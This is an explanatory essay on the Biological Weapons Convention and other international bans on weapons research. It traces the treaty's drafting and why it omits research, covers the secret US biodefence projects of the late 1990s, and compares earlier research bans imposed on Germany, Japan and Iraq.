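# International bans on dangerous research: the Biological Weapons Convention and its enforcement

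## The basics of weapons treaties and research bans

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty in which 189 states have promised never to develop, produce or stockpile weapons made from germs or toxins. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Similar treaties cover chemical and nuclear weapons. Some national laws, government funding rules and agreements among scientists go further and forbid particular kinds of experiment. All these rules are meant to keep a dangerous capability out of people's hands, but some apply earlier in the work than others.

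A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on making or keeping weapons, because research leaves fewer traces. A weapons factory needs a site, supplies and a workforce, and a stockpile has to be stored somewhere, but research may produce only a page of notes or something that four people know. Research is also harder to undo. Article II of the Convention gave each party nine months to destroy its biological weapons or turn them to peaceful purposes, but no government could get rid of its scientists' knowledge in the same way.

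Research leaves fainter traces in some fields than in others, since some research needs large, conspicuous equipment. Work on biological weapons is hard to detect. A state can make, transfer and hide them more easily than nuclear or chemical weapons, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) for states that have not yet joined.

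### From research to use

Lawyers and diplomats divide the path to a weapon into stages. Suppose that states wanted to ban a horn loud enough to wake a whole town. An acoustician who measures how far sound carries across a valley at night is doing research, which is work done to gain knowledge before anyone designs a weapon. An engineer who uses those measurements to design a horn and test prototypes is doing development. Making five hundred horns is production, storing them is stockpiling, and sounding one is use.

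| Stage | In the example | What an outsider might notice | First worldwide treaty to ban it for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Measuring how sound carries | A microphone and a notebook | None |
| Development | Designing and testing a horn | Noise from the tests, orders for odd parts | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Production | Making five hundred horns | A workshop, deliveries, staff | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
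| Possession | Keeping them in a shed | The shed and its guard | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Use | Sounding one at three in the morning | Everyone is awake | Geneva Protocol, 1925 |

A ban can apply to use, possession, development or research. If it covers only use, every town may lawfully keep a shed full of horns, and its neighbours learn of a breach too late to prevent it. A ban on possession gives inspectors an object to look for. A ban on development also covers the engineer's work, but someone then has to tell a prototype of the forbidden horn from a prototype of a ship's foghorn. A ban on research would be the broadest and would disrupt the most legitimate work, because the acoustician's measurements also help people design concert halls.

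The first two stages are hard to separate in practice. A second night of measurements might be more research or the first test of a design, and which it is can depend on what the acoustician intends to do next.

### Dual use

Knowledge, materials and equipment are dual-use when they can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. Examples include the acoustician's measurements and much of what a microbiology laboratory owns. The Convention's negotiators dealt with this by tying the ban to purpose, so it covers agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article X, reproduced in NTI's *BTWC Text*, also gives parties the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development.

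That promise conflicts with the ban whenever a shipment could be used for either peaceful work or weapons. Exporting states want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help someone build a weapon. Some importing states want to be able to challenge a refusal. Both groups have held these views for decades and discuss them at length at every review conference, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who follows the Convention's meetings for non-governmental organisations.

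Defensive research raises the same difficulty inside a single laboratory, because protecting a population against a disease weapon requires knowing what such a weapon could do. The United States faced this difficulty when it gave up its own biological weapons.

### From the Geneva Protocol to the present treaties

The modern law begins with the one-page Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925. Its parties accepted a ban on using poisonous gases in war and agreed to extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare" (reprinted in The Trench, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). The Protocol took effect in 1928, and The Trench, a research site on disarmament, counted 147 parties in June 2025. The Protocol banned only the use of these weapons, so a state could still study, make and store them. It also bound the parties only in their dealings with one another.

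On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon went much further, though only for the United States. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he renounced all methods of biological warfare because, he said, the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He asked the Department of Defense to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks, and he limited American biological research to defence, such as immunisation and safety measures. The country also gave up first use of chemical weapons but kept them for deterrence and retaliation.

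A secret order of the same day, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), contained a qualification that the public statement lacked. In the order, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that the new policy did not rule out research into offensive aspects of biological agents where planners needed it to work out their defences. This is reasonable, since nobody can prepare for a threat they have not studied, but an outsider who looked only at the experiments might have been unable to tell whether they served defence or attack. Nixon also did not rely on other governments to follow his example, and both documents provided for American intelligence to keep watching foreign biological programmes.

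Nixon also backed the principles of a British draft treaty on biological weapons, and negotiations in Geneva produced the Biological Weapons Convention two years later. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain such weapons. This list does not include research. It also omits use, as Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out, but the Convention reaffirms the 1925 Protocol, which bans use. A state that may not make, acquire or keep a weapon also has no lawful way to use one, so UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN's web page on the treaty, describes use as effectively prohibited.

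Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention obliged the parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and the negotiations took another two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and it created an organisation in The Hague to check that states comply. The third main treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and commits all its other parties not to have them.

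### How a treaty binds

A treaty binds a state only if that state consents, usually by signing the treaty and then ratifying it. To ratify, a government completes the steps its constitution requires, often including a vote in parliament, and then submits a formal document confirming ratification. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties, defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. A state that missed the signing period can accede, which has the same effect in a single step. A state that has ratified or acceded is called a State party.

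Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it back because of a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol covered herbicides and riot-control agents. The Senate gave its consent on 16 December 1974, the president ratified the Convention on 22 January 1975, and the government deposited its ratification on 26 March, according to the National Academies Press copy of the treaty. The Convention took effect that day because it required twenty-two ratifications, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. As Nixon noted in 1969, the Senate had still not approved the Geneva Protocol, forty-four years after the conference that drew it up.

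A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a weaker duty than a full party. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed it.

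Each state also decides for itself whether to accept changes to the Convention or leave it. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties has accepted it, but it binds only the states that accept it. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the Convention's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must say what those events are, but the party itself judges whether they meet this standard.

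These rules bind governments, so they reach a microbiologist in a private laboratory through national law. Article IV obliges every party to take whatever measures it needs to prohibit and prevent the forbidden work on its territory or anywhere under its control. The Convention has no provisions that apply automatically inside a country, so UNODA holds that every party must adopt its own measures. South Africa's *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, 1993*, for example, includes the text of the Convention as a schedule. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required states, whether or not they are parties to the Convention, to outlaw the making or possession of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons by terrorists and other private actors.

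### Verification and enforcement

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its obligations. Enforcement is the action others take against a state or person after finding a breach. Different bodies carry out the two, and one can fail while the other functions, though people often confuse them.

The division between inspection and enforcement is clearest for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds to its board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Decisions about sanctions and military action belong to the Council, not the agency. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, describes this sequence in Iran's case. The first warning came from an Iranian opposition group, which exposed secret nuclear work in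 2002. The agency then inspected and found Iran in violation, and the Council imposed sanctions.

A rule can also remain in effect after the means of checking it are gone. Russia halted on-site inspections in 2022 under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear arms, and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits, but from then on neither could send inspectors to confirm that the other was doing so.

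The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with 193 member states. It carries out routine inspections and can also make a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another party finds suspicious. The Biological Weapons Convention provides for neither type of inspection. Its parties agree to consult one another about problems, and a party that believes another is cheating may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, which the accuser has to find without an inspectorate's help. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

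### The Convention today

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created its Implementation Support Unit in 2006 to run their meetings and handle their paperwork. The last review conference raised the unit's size from three people to four, according to its background document for a UN conference on the Middle East (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The parties share the costs on the UN's usual scale, and the sums are small. UNODA estimates that joining would cost Djibouti 21 dollars and Israel 11,922 dollars.

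Every year the parties are supposed to submit confidence-building measures, which are reports on topics including high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. No outside body checks these reports. As of September 2025, the highest number of parties to report in one year was 113, about three in five.

The treaty requires only one review conference, five years after it took effect, but the parties have held one about every five years since 1980. The tenth is due in 2027. Decisions are made by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The ninth conference, in 2022, set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, two decades after talks on an inspection protocol had collapsed. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of a report, according to CBW Events.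 That agreement is provisional, and no state has to stand by any of the text unless all the parties adopt the whole report. They have five working days left to do so, in December.

Observers disagree about how much the Convention's lack of verification matters. Wasil and colleagues conclude that it has undermined the treaty, citing the Soviet Union, which ran a secret weapons programme while a party to the Convention until defectors exposed it. Guthrie acknowledges the weakness but stresses that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared, and he gives the Convention a major share of the credit. The Soviet case is solid evidence that a determined cheat could escape detection under the treaty. Guthrie's claim is harder to test because it requires a comparison with a world without the Convention, and because governments may have avoided these weapons for the reason Nixon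 gave in 1969, that nobody could be sure of controlling them.

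## What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids and why it omits research

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention states the ban in one sentence of seventy words, with no annex or list of germs. According to the National Academies copy, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins that lack a peaceful justification, or the weapons to deliver them. Disputes about what a laboratory may lawfully do usually concern this wording.

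### Article I, phrase by phrase

The Convention's phrase "never in any circumstances" rules out retaliation, so a state that suffers a biological attack still has no right to make such weapons of its own. The Geneva Protocol had let a state keep biological weapons in reserve in case an enemy used them first. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law who wrote a 2021 introductory note to the Convention for the United Nations, reads the phrase as giving up reciprocity in both acquiring and using biological weapons.

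The first three verbs name successive stages on the path to a weapon. "Otherwise acquire" covers a state that buys, borrows or steals, and "retain" covers whatever a state already owned when it joined. "Retain" is useful because an existing stock can be kept without making or buying anything, as happened when the Central Intelligence Agency disobeyed Nixon's 1969 order to destroy the country's stocks. The agency kept a large collection of pathogens and toxins, in fairly small amounts, which came to light in 1975. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg recounts this in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* (2004).

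The ban covers microbes and other biological agents, and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as snake venom, and unlike germs they cannot multiply or spread from person to person. The quoted words also cover a toxin that a chemist synthesises without any living organism. Britain's original draft left toxins out. Sweden proposed adding them in April 1970, the United States tabled an amendment that June, and Britain accepted it in July, according to NZPA-Reuter's *GERM WARFARE Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*.

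Article I covers agents and toxins only when their type or quantity cannot be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It gives no figure, so each government judges for itself what quantity is justified. In 2002 the US Department of Defense told the *Washington Post* that it set no quantitative thresholds for the agents it held and that the amounts were "generally small".

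"Prophylactic" refers to preventing disease, and "protective" refers to shielding people from it. In Tuzmukhamedov's reading, the two words can cover vaccines, antidotes, methods of treatment, protective clothing and filtration systems. The Convention does not define "other peaceful purposes", so the phrase could include uses in farming, industry and teaching.

Article I allows agents and toxins to be kept for protective purposes, but it makes no such exception for weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war. A government can therefore justify keeping bacteria by citing vaccine work, but it is less clear that it can justify building a germ bomb for any purpose. American officials later disagreed about whether it could.

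### The general purpose criterion

A party to the convention may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain any biological agent or toxin unless a prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purpose justifies both its type and its quantity. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

A company that makes a vaccine may keep live stocks of the disease germ for that work, even if the germ is as dangerous as any weapon, because preventing the disease justifies having it. The quantity must also fit that purpose. If the company grew a hundred times more than its vaccine production could use, and had no other peaceful explanation, the surplus would be illegal even if nothing else had changed. In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed signs that distinguish a weapons plant from a legitimate one, including raw materials that do not match the plant's output.

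A clinic might keep a small vial of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that doctors inject in tiny doses to relax muscles. The clinic complies with the convention because the toxin has a medical use and the amount is reasonable for the number of patients.

Now suppose an army takes the same vial for a project to spread the toxin over enemy troops. No peaceful purpose justifies the toxin's type or quantity any more, so the vial becomes illegal under the rule on agents. The delivery device is illegal under the rule on weapons. If the army wanted the vial only to check that its detectors worked, the purpose would be protective and the vial would be lawful. Chemical analysis of the vial would give the same result in the clinic, the weapons project and the detector laboratory.

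The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from the same idea. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection, and has types and quantities consistent with that purpose. It also lists certain chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have been used as weapons, or closely resemble those that have, and that have few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more industrial uses, under looser controls. A party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

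With lists and limits, inspectors can check compliance by measuring. A country with two tonnes of a Schedule 1 chemical is in breach whatever its officials say about their intentions, and a company can look up whether it has to report a product. But lists go out of date. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 belonged to a family that was not on the schedules, and the parties added such agents only in 2019. Chlorine, which water companies buy in bulk, has never been on the schedules. Both are still illegal as weapons, because the lists mainly guide inspections and the purpose rule applies to every toxic chemical.

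The Biological Weapons Convention has only the purpose rule, so it already covers a germ that somebody engineers next year. But the rule gives inspectors no threshold to measure against, and a government can plausibly defend almost any stock as vaccine work. Borrowing the chemical treaty's quantity limits would help only partly, because living germs multiply, unlike nerve agent, and a small stock of them therefore reveals less about what its owner could do.

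### The British clause on research

Neither treaty lists research among the acts it forbids. In August 1968 Fred Mulley, Britain's minister responsible for disarmament, submitted a working paper in Geneva that proposed banning research aimed at producing biological weapons. In the passage Leitenberg quotes, the paper also proposed giving civil health authorities access to any research that might arouse suspicion. The work would be open to international investigation if necessary, and to public scrutiny as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed.

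Mulley followed this with a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces. Under its Article II(b), each party undertook "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production of the kind prohibited" elsewhere in the article. The draft dropped the working paper's provisions on openness but kept a complaints procedure, under which the Security Council could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate a suspected breach.

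That November, a member of Parliament asked about adding international inspections. The minister George Thomson replied that inspections of biological sites would have to be so intrusive that they would be "politically unacceptable to many states" (Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*). Britain was thus proposing to ban some kinds of research without giving anyone a routine right to inspect laboratories.

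The research clause disappeared when other governments took over the drafting. The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but on 30 March 1971 it submitted its own draft treaty on biological weapons alone, on behalf of itself and eight allies. The *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) names the same three activities in its title as the final treaty does, and the title does not mention research. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted identical texts, and the UN General Assembly approved the Convention in December by 110 votes to none.

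Britain had other priorities by then. In November 1971 the minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the final text stemmed "directly from a Soviet redraft" (Hansard (1971)). He said it differed from the British version mainly in lacking an express ban on use and a procedure for complaints about use. He did not mention research, and he said Britain's main effort that year had gone into getting use covered.

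| | British draft, July 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Yes, in any circumstances | Not by name, but the text reaffirms the Geneva Protocol |
| Ban on research | Yes, if aimed at forbidden production | No |
| Ban on development | Not by name | Yes |
| Ban on production and acquisition | Yes | Yes |
| Toxins | No | Yes |
| Time allowed for destroying stocks | Three months | Nine months |
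| Where a victim of attack complains | UN Secretary-General, who investigates | Security Council, which may investigate |

Leitenberg attributes the omission of research to the American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text. It is less clear which of them objected to the British clause on research, and why. The United States had an obvious motive, because Nixon's secret order of 1969 allowed some offensive research for the sake of defence, and the clause would have invited questions about that work. The Soviet Union's shorter list of forbidden acts looks suspicious only in hindsight, because the country went on to run a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty.

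Omitting the word "research" probably mattered less than it seems. Designing a germ bomb is "research aimed at production" in the British text and helping to "develop" a weapon in the final one, so both forbid it. The texts differ on earlier work, such as a study in which a defence ministry's scientists compare diseases and recommend one for a weapon. The British clause would have forbidden that study. Under the Convention, the ministry could argue that its scientists had only been reading and thinking, and that nobody had started to develop anything. That argument would be hard to refute, because governments have never agreed on a precise boundary between research and development.

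### The argument for leaving research out

Whatever the negotiators' motives, there is a serious argument for the omission:

1. A country cannot protect its people against a disease weapon without studying what such a weapon could do.
2. The experiments that teach defenders about a threat can also help an attacker.
3. Only purpose separates defensive from offensive research, and outsiders cannot see purpose in a laboratory.

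On this view, a ban on research would either stop work that protects people or have no effect on anyone willing to lie.

The analysts who prepared Nixon's decision in 1969 agreed that even a purely defensive programme would require some offensive research and development. The objection is that this reasoning sets no obvious limit on such work. About a year after Nixon's announcement, the army listed work that it wanted to count as defensive, including producing virulent strains of new agents and then developing defences against them. One official said that this sounded "very much like [what] we were doing before", according to a press report that Leitenberg quotes.

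Some critics also argue that the military need not do this research. In 1989 Congressman Wayne Owens proposed moving all medical research on biological defence from the Department of Defense to the civilian National Institutes of Health, but it was never moved. The change would have made defensive research look less threatening, but someone would still have had to do it. The British clause would have allowed defensive research, since it covered only research aimed at producing weapons. The need for defence is a good reason to reject a ban on all research into dangerous germs, but Britain had not proposed such a ban.

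There is strong evidence that the same experiment can serve offensive or defensive work. Scientists at Vector, a Soviet virus institute, altered a vaccine virus to carry material from another disease. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation that ran part of the Soviet weapons programme, said they were rehearsing for a smallpox weapon. Vector's officials said they were looking for a better vaccine. American army researchers had used closely related techniques to develop vaccines, and civilian laboratories around the world use them in cancer research and gene therapy. Leitenberg has no doubt that the Soviet programme was offensive, but he concludes that nobody could settle this dispute from Alibek's and the officials' claims alone.

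David Huxsoll, who had directed the army's medical institute for infectious diseases, part of the American defence programme, disputed this claim before Congress in 1989. He said the overlap is confined to basic research. After that, a vaccine developer tries to weaken the germ, while a weapon maker tries to strengthen it, produce it in enormous quantities, keep it stable and find ways to spread it. If Huxsoll is right, a treaty could forbid the later kinds of research and leave basic science alone. Leitenberg answers that the American defence programme was already doing or planning at least some of the work Huxsoll assigned to weapon makers, most clearly on methods of dissemination. Defensive and offensive research do diverge, but later and less cleanly than Huxsoll suggested.

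The main argument for omitting research is that its purpose is hard to see. In 1970 Leitenberg, who had worked in laboratories, studied whether an observer could tell offensive from defensive research. He concluded that it was perhaps possible, but that the answer depended largely on what the observer already knew or suspected about the country's overall programme. He later admitted that this conclusion was circular, which "significantly undercut its value".

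Outsiders had trouble judging individual projects. In 2001 a German group called the Sunshine Project accused the country's military laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because one of them held a bacterium with an added gene for antibiotic resistance. Leitenberg found that Swedish defence researchers had supplied the strain with the resistance already in it as an ordinary laboratory marker. The group later accepted that there was no aggressive intent. In the United States, Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto reviewed 329 biotechnology projects funded by the Pentagon between 1980 and 1986 and picked out 86 that seemed the most explicitly offensive. Leitenberg repeatedly asked them for their criteria but did not get a detailed explanation.

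Inspectors might infer intentions from circumstances, as courts do, but the 1993 list of signs of a weapons plant is better suited to identifying factories than experiments. It sets out about forty contrasts between weapons plants and legitimate ones, including military funding, unusually high pay, heavy security, a lack of commercial products and equipment for filling munitions. Some of these signs also fit innocent places, since a public health laboratory that studies rare diseases will hold foreign pathogens behind locked doors.

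If research should be left out of the treaty because its purpose is hard to see, the same reasoning also counts against the general purpose criterion, which depends on purpose for every germ and toxin it covers. A defender of the omission can fairly answer that purpose gets easier to see as work advances, because a weapon maker eventually orders unusual equipment, grows more than any vaccine requires and builds something to spread it. But this means that research differs from later work only in how hard its purpose is to see.

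The three premises make a good case that inspectors could not police a ban on research, but a weaker case that the treaty should not have contained one. A rule can be useful even if inspections cannot enforce it. Under the British clause, a defector or a leaked order could have proved a breach at the research stage, before anyone designed a weapon. But the clause would also have led to more accusations like the Sunshine Project's, made against laboratories with nothing to hide.

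### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, *New York Times*) revealed that the United States had been running secret projects that copied the main steps in building a biological arsenal. They included a model of a germ bomb, a small germ factory and a plan to engineer a more dangerous form of anthrax. Three agencies ran the projects, and all three called their work defensive.

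The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed bombs that release germs as a mist. After failing to obtain one, it had a replica built to learn how well the design would spread its contents. A contractor ran two sets of tests with a harmless substitute for germs. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb needs.

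The CIA's lawyers concluded that the Convention allowed the project because its intent was defensive. The White House found out only after the work had begun, and several departments reviewed the project and reached the same conclusion. Officials debated the question again after the tests ended in 2000, and this time they disagreed. A State Department official argued, and another official agreed, that the ban on developing or acquiring weapons ruled out even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

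Bacchus was a project of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Its staff bought commercially available equipment and built a small production plant in the Nevada desert. They wanted to find out how easily a terrorist group or a hostile government could do the same, and whether buying the equipment, building the plant or running it would leave signs that an intelligence service could detect. The plant made only a harmless substitute for germs. According to Miller and colleagues, the Pentagon did not report the project to the White House.

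The Defense Intelligence Agency's Project Jefferson included a plan to recreate a modified anthrax bacterium that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. They reported that the strain could overcome Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. The United States was vaccinating its soldiers with a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would protect against this strain. It asked Russia for a sample but never received one. The CIA had considered making the strain itself but hesitated because no report showed that an adversary was trying to turn it into a weapon. According to Leitenberg, the army's medical institute had already declined to repeat this kind of Soviet work because it might violate the Convention.

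When the plan was disclosed, nobody had made the new strain. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said work would begin only after legal reviews and briefings to Congress were complete, and that the reviews so far had found the plan lawful (Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). The Department of Defense gave its final approval in mid-October.

Clarke also said that agencies had consulted each other thoroughly about all the work. That is hard to reconcile with what Miller and colleagues reported about the Nevada plant, or with Leitenberg's finding that the National Security Council official responsible for chemical and biological weapons had not known about two of the three projects.

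Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Some officials from the Clinton administration were more concerned about the combination of projects, and pointed out that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had worked on a model bomb, a germ factory and a stronger anthrax at the same time. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other governments to pass off their own work as biodefence.

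Article I applies differently to the three projects. Bacchus is the easiest to defend, because the plant made no prohibited agent and was not equipment for using one. The anthrax plan falls under the rule on agents, which allows them for protective purposes. There is a good case that a small sample for testing a vaccine soldiers were already receiving meets that condition, although the strain's resistance to a vaccine would also be useful to an attacker.

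Clear Vision is the hardest project to defend. Building it was development in the ordinary sense of the word, and the rule on weapons has no exception for protective work. The CIA could still argue that its replica was not "designed" for hostile purposes because it was incomplete and built for tests. But Soviet engineers had designed the original for hostile purposes, and Article I does not settle whether "designed" refers to the object's design or to the builder's reason for making it.

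The Convention's omission of research did little to help the American government in this dispute. Officials did call the work research, but building and testing a model of a bomb goes beyond gaining knowledge, and their case rested on the claim that the work was protective. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* accepts that most American biodefence is clearly harmless, but finds projects of this kind, which governments call threat assessment, less credibly defensive. Any government can call its work threat assessment, and a weapons programme would need to answer many of the same questions about how well a germ spreads and whether a vaccine stops it.

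James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the Convention, considered the secret work "foolish, but not illegal". He thought research on germs or even munitions could be justified in some cases, but that scientists and the public should be able to examine it. The United States instead left all three projects out of its yearly confidence-building reports, although Leitenberg judges that they met the criteria for inclusion.

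## Bans that name research or one visible step of it

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, some rules forbid research by name. Victorious states imposed most of these rules on countries they had defeated, although Iran accepted one in negotiations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't restrict research on nuclear weapons but forbids nuclear explosions, which other countries can detect from a distance.

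### Germany after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) came close to restricting research. Article 171 prohibited Germany from making or importing poison gas and tanks, and other articles banned its air force and submarines. Article 177 barred universities, along with shooting clubs and veterans' societies, from dealing with "any military matters" or having links with the war ministry. But this article belonged to a chapter on recruitment and training, and was mainly meant to stop Germany from building a hidden reserve of soldiers.

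Allied officers enforced these rules through control commissions, which could travel anywhere in Germany. The German army therefore moved some of its forbidden work to the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty and where the commissions had no right to go. The army ran a flying school at Lipetsk from 1925, a poison gas test site from 1928 and a tank school near Kazan from 1929. German officers trained and tested equipment at these sites, and in return the Soviet army learned about German technology.

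In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the two armies' secret dealings, the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in the German parliament, and the government fell. Even so, the Allies withdrew their military control commission the following month, and the gas site and the tank school opened after the disclosure. The work in the Soviet Union ended only in 1933, when relations broke down after Hitler came to power. By then Germany had a small group of experienced pilots and tank officers, and it had tested designs that it could not have tested openly at home.

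### Law No. 25

After the Second World War, the Allies occupied Germany and governed it through the Control Council, a body of American, British, French and Soviet commanders. In April 1946 the council issued Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, which is probably the most explicit research ban of the cases here. Its stated aim was to prohibit scientific research for military purposes and direct other research "along peaceful lines".

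The law treated applied and fundamental research differently. Applied research meant putting knowledge to industrial use, improving manufacturing processes or testing prototypes. The law banned such research on any mainly military matter and on listed subjects including nuclear physics, rockets, aircraft engines and shipbuilding. Applied research on a second list of subjects, which included ordinary industrial products such as ball bearings and synthetic rubber, required written permission.

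Under the law, fundamental research meant exploratory work towards new knowledge. The law forbade such research if it was mainly military. It allowed other fundamental research unless it needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for military applied research, so inspectors could look for those installations. A physicist who had notified the authorities could study the atomic nucleus with modest instruments, but could not build a large machine for the purpose.

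Each laboratory needed a licence, and the commander of its zone could inspect it. The Control Council required every laboratory to register its scientists and submit technical reports every four months. These reports had to list each problem under study, its possible uses and its funding, with enough data for an expert to check the results. Breaking the law could lead to prison or, in serious cases, death or hard labour for life. The law did not treat past weapons work as a reason in itself to dismiss a scientist.

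Laboratories did file these reports, and the CIA's *Research Establishments* describes a complete set from the American zone for 1946 to 1948. Officials may not have been able to judge them well. In *Science as Reparations*, Edelstein (1948), a former State Department adviser on reparations, complained that two separate bureaucracies supervised research in the American zone and that the officials who approved projects understood little about science. Edelstein also said that German scientists in the Soviet zone reportedly had generous funding and every encouragement. Both sides were competing to recruit German scientists, so the governments that restricted German research were also trying to benefit from it.

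In the western zones, new laws replaced Law No. 25 in 1949 and 1950. According to *Im Widerstreit der Meinungen* (Gleitsmann 1988), a history of West Germany's first nuclear research centre, the 1950 law gave pure science more freedom but still banned building reactors and particle accelerators. West German scientists and officials planned a reactor anyway. In December 1953 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer asked a Bavarian minister to keep the matter confidential while the ban lasted, because publicity could harm the country's foreign relations. Planning was well advanced when West Germany became sovereign on 5 May 1955, and the government chose the reactor's site that June.

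Gleitsmann treats the ban as ending when West Germany regained sovereignty, but *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation* notes that the restrictions on reactors and uranium metal were expressly lifted only on 1 January 1960. In the settlement that restored its sovereignty, West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, though the promise did not restrict research.

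West Germany never built a nuclear weapon, but the research ban was only part of the reason. At first the country was poor and occupied, and later it depended on the United States for its defence. The reactor plans show that a ban can prevent construction more easily than it can prevent planning, though they were for civilian purposes and are not evidence of a secret weapons programme.

### Japan's cyclotrons

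In September 1945, the American occupation authorities in Japan ordered the government to prohibit research on large-scale uranium separation. In November, American troops broke up the cyclotrons at laboratories in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto and dumped the parts at sea. Cyclotrons accelerate charged particles, and physicists used them to study atomic nuclei and to make radioactive material for biology and medicine.

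The physicist Yoshio Nishina had received permission to use his Tokyo cyclotron for biological and medical research, but the authorities withdrew that permission. American scientists protested that the troops had wrecked instruments of basic science, and the War Department admitted that it had not consulted its scientific advisers before ordering the destruction. In 1947 the Far Eastern Commission, through which the Allies set occupation policy, extended the ban to all research on atomic energy. The ban ended with the occupation in April 1952, and Japanese physicists began building cyclotrons again.

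Destroying the cyclotrons was easy to verify, but it had little value as arms control. Japan had no nuclear weapon for them to support, and its physicists still knew how to build them. The troops removed conspicuous, dual-use equipment, which mainly harmed peaceful research.

### Iraq under Resolutions 687 and 707

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to let its chemical and biological weapons be destroyed, removed or rendered harmless, along with all related "research, development, support and manufacturing facilities". It also had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons or any research facilities related to them. The Council invited Iraq to ratify the Biological Weapons Convention, which Iraq had signed in 1972, and Iraq ratified it in 1991.

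The resolution named research facilities, which inspectors could visit and destroy, but it did not ban studying a subject. In August 1991, after inspectors had caught Iraq hiding nuclear equipment, the Council adopted Resolution 707, which required Iraq to halt "all nuclear activities of any kind" except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. This made even research on an ordinary power reactor illegal, so inspectors no longer had to decide whether a nuclear experiment was peaceful.

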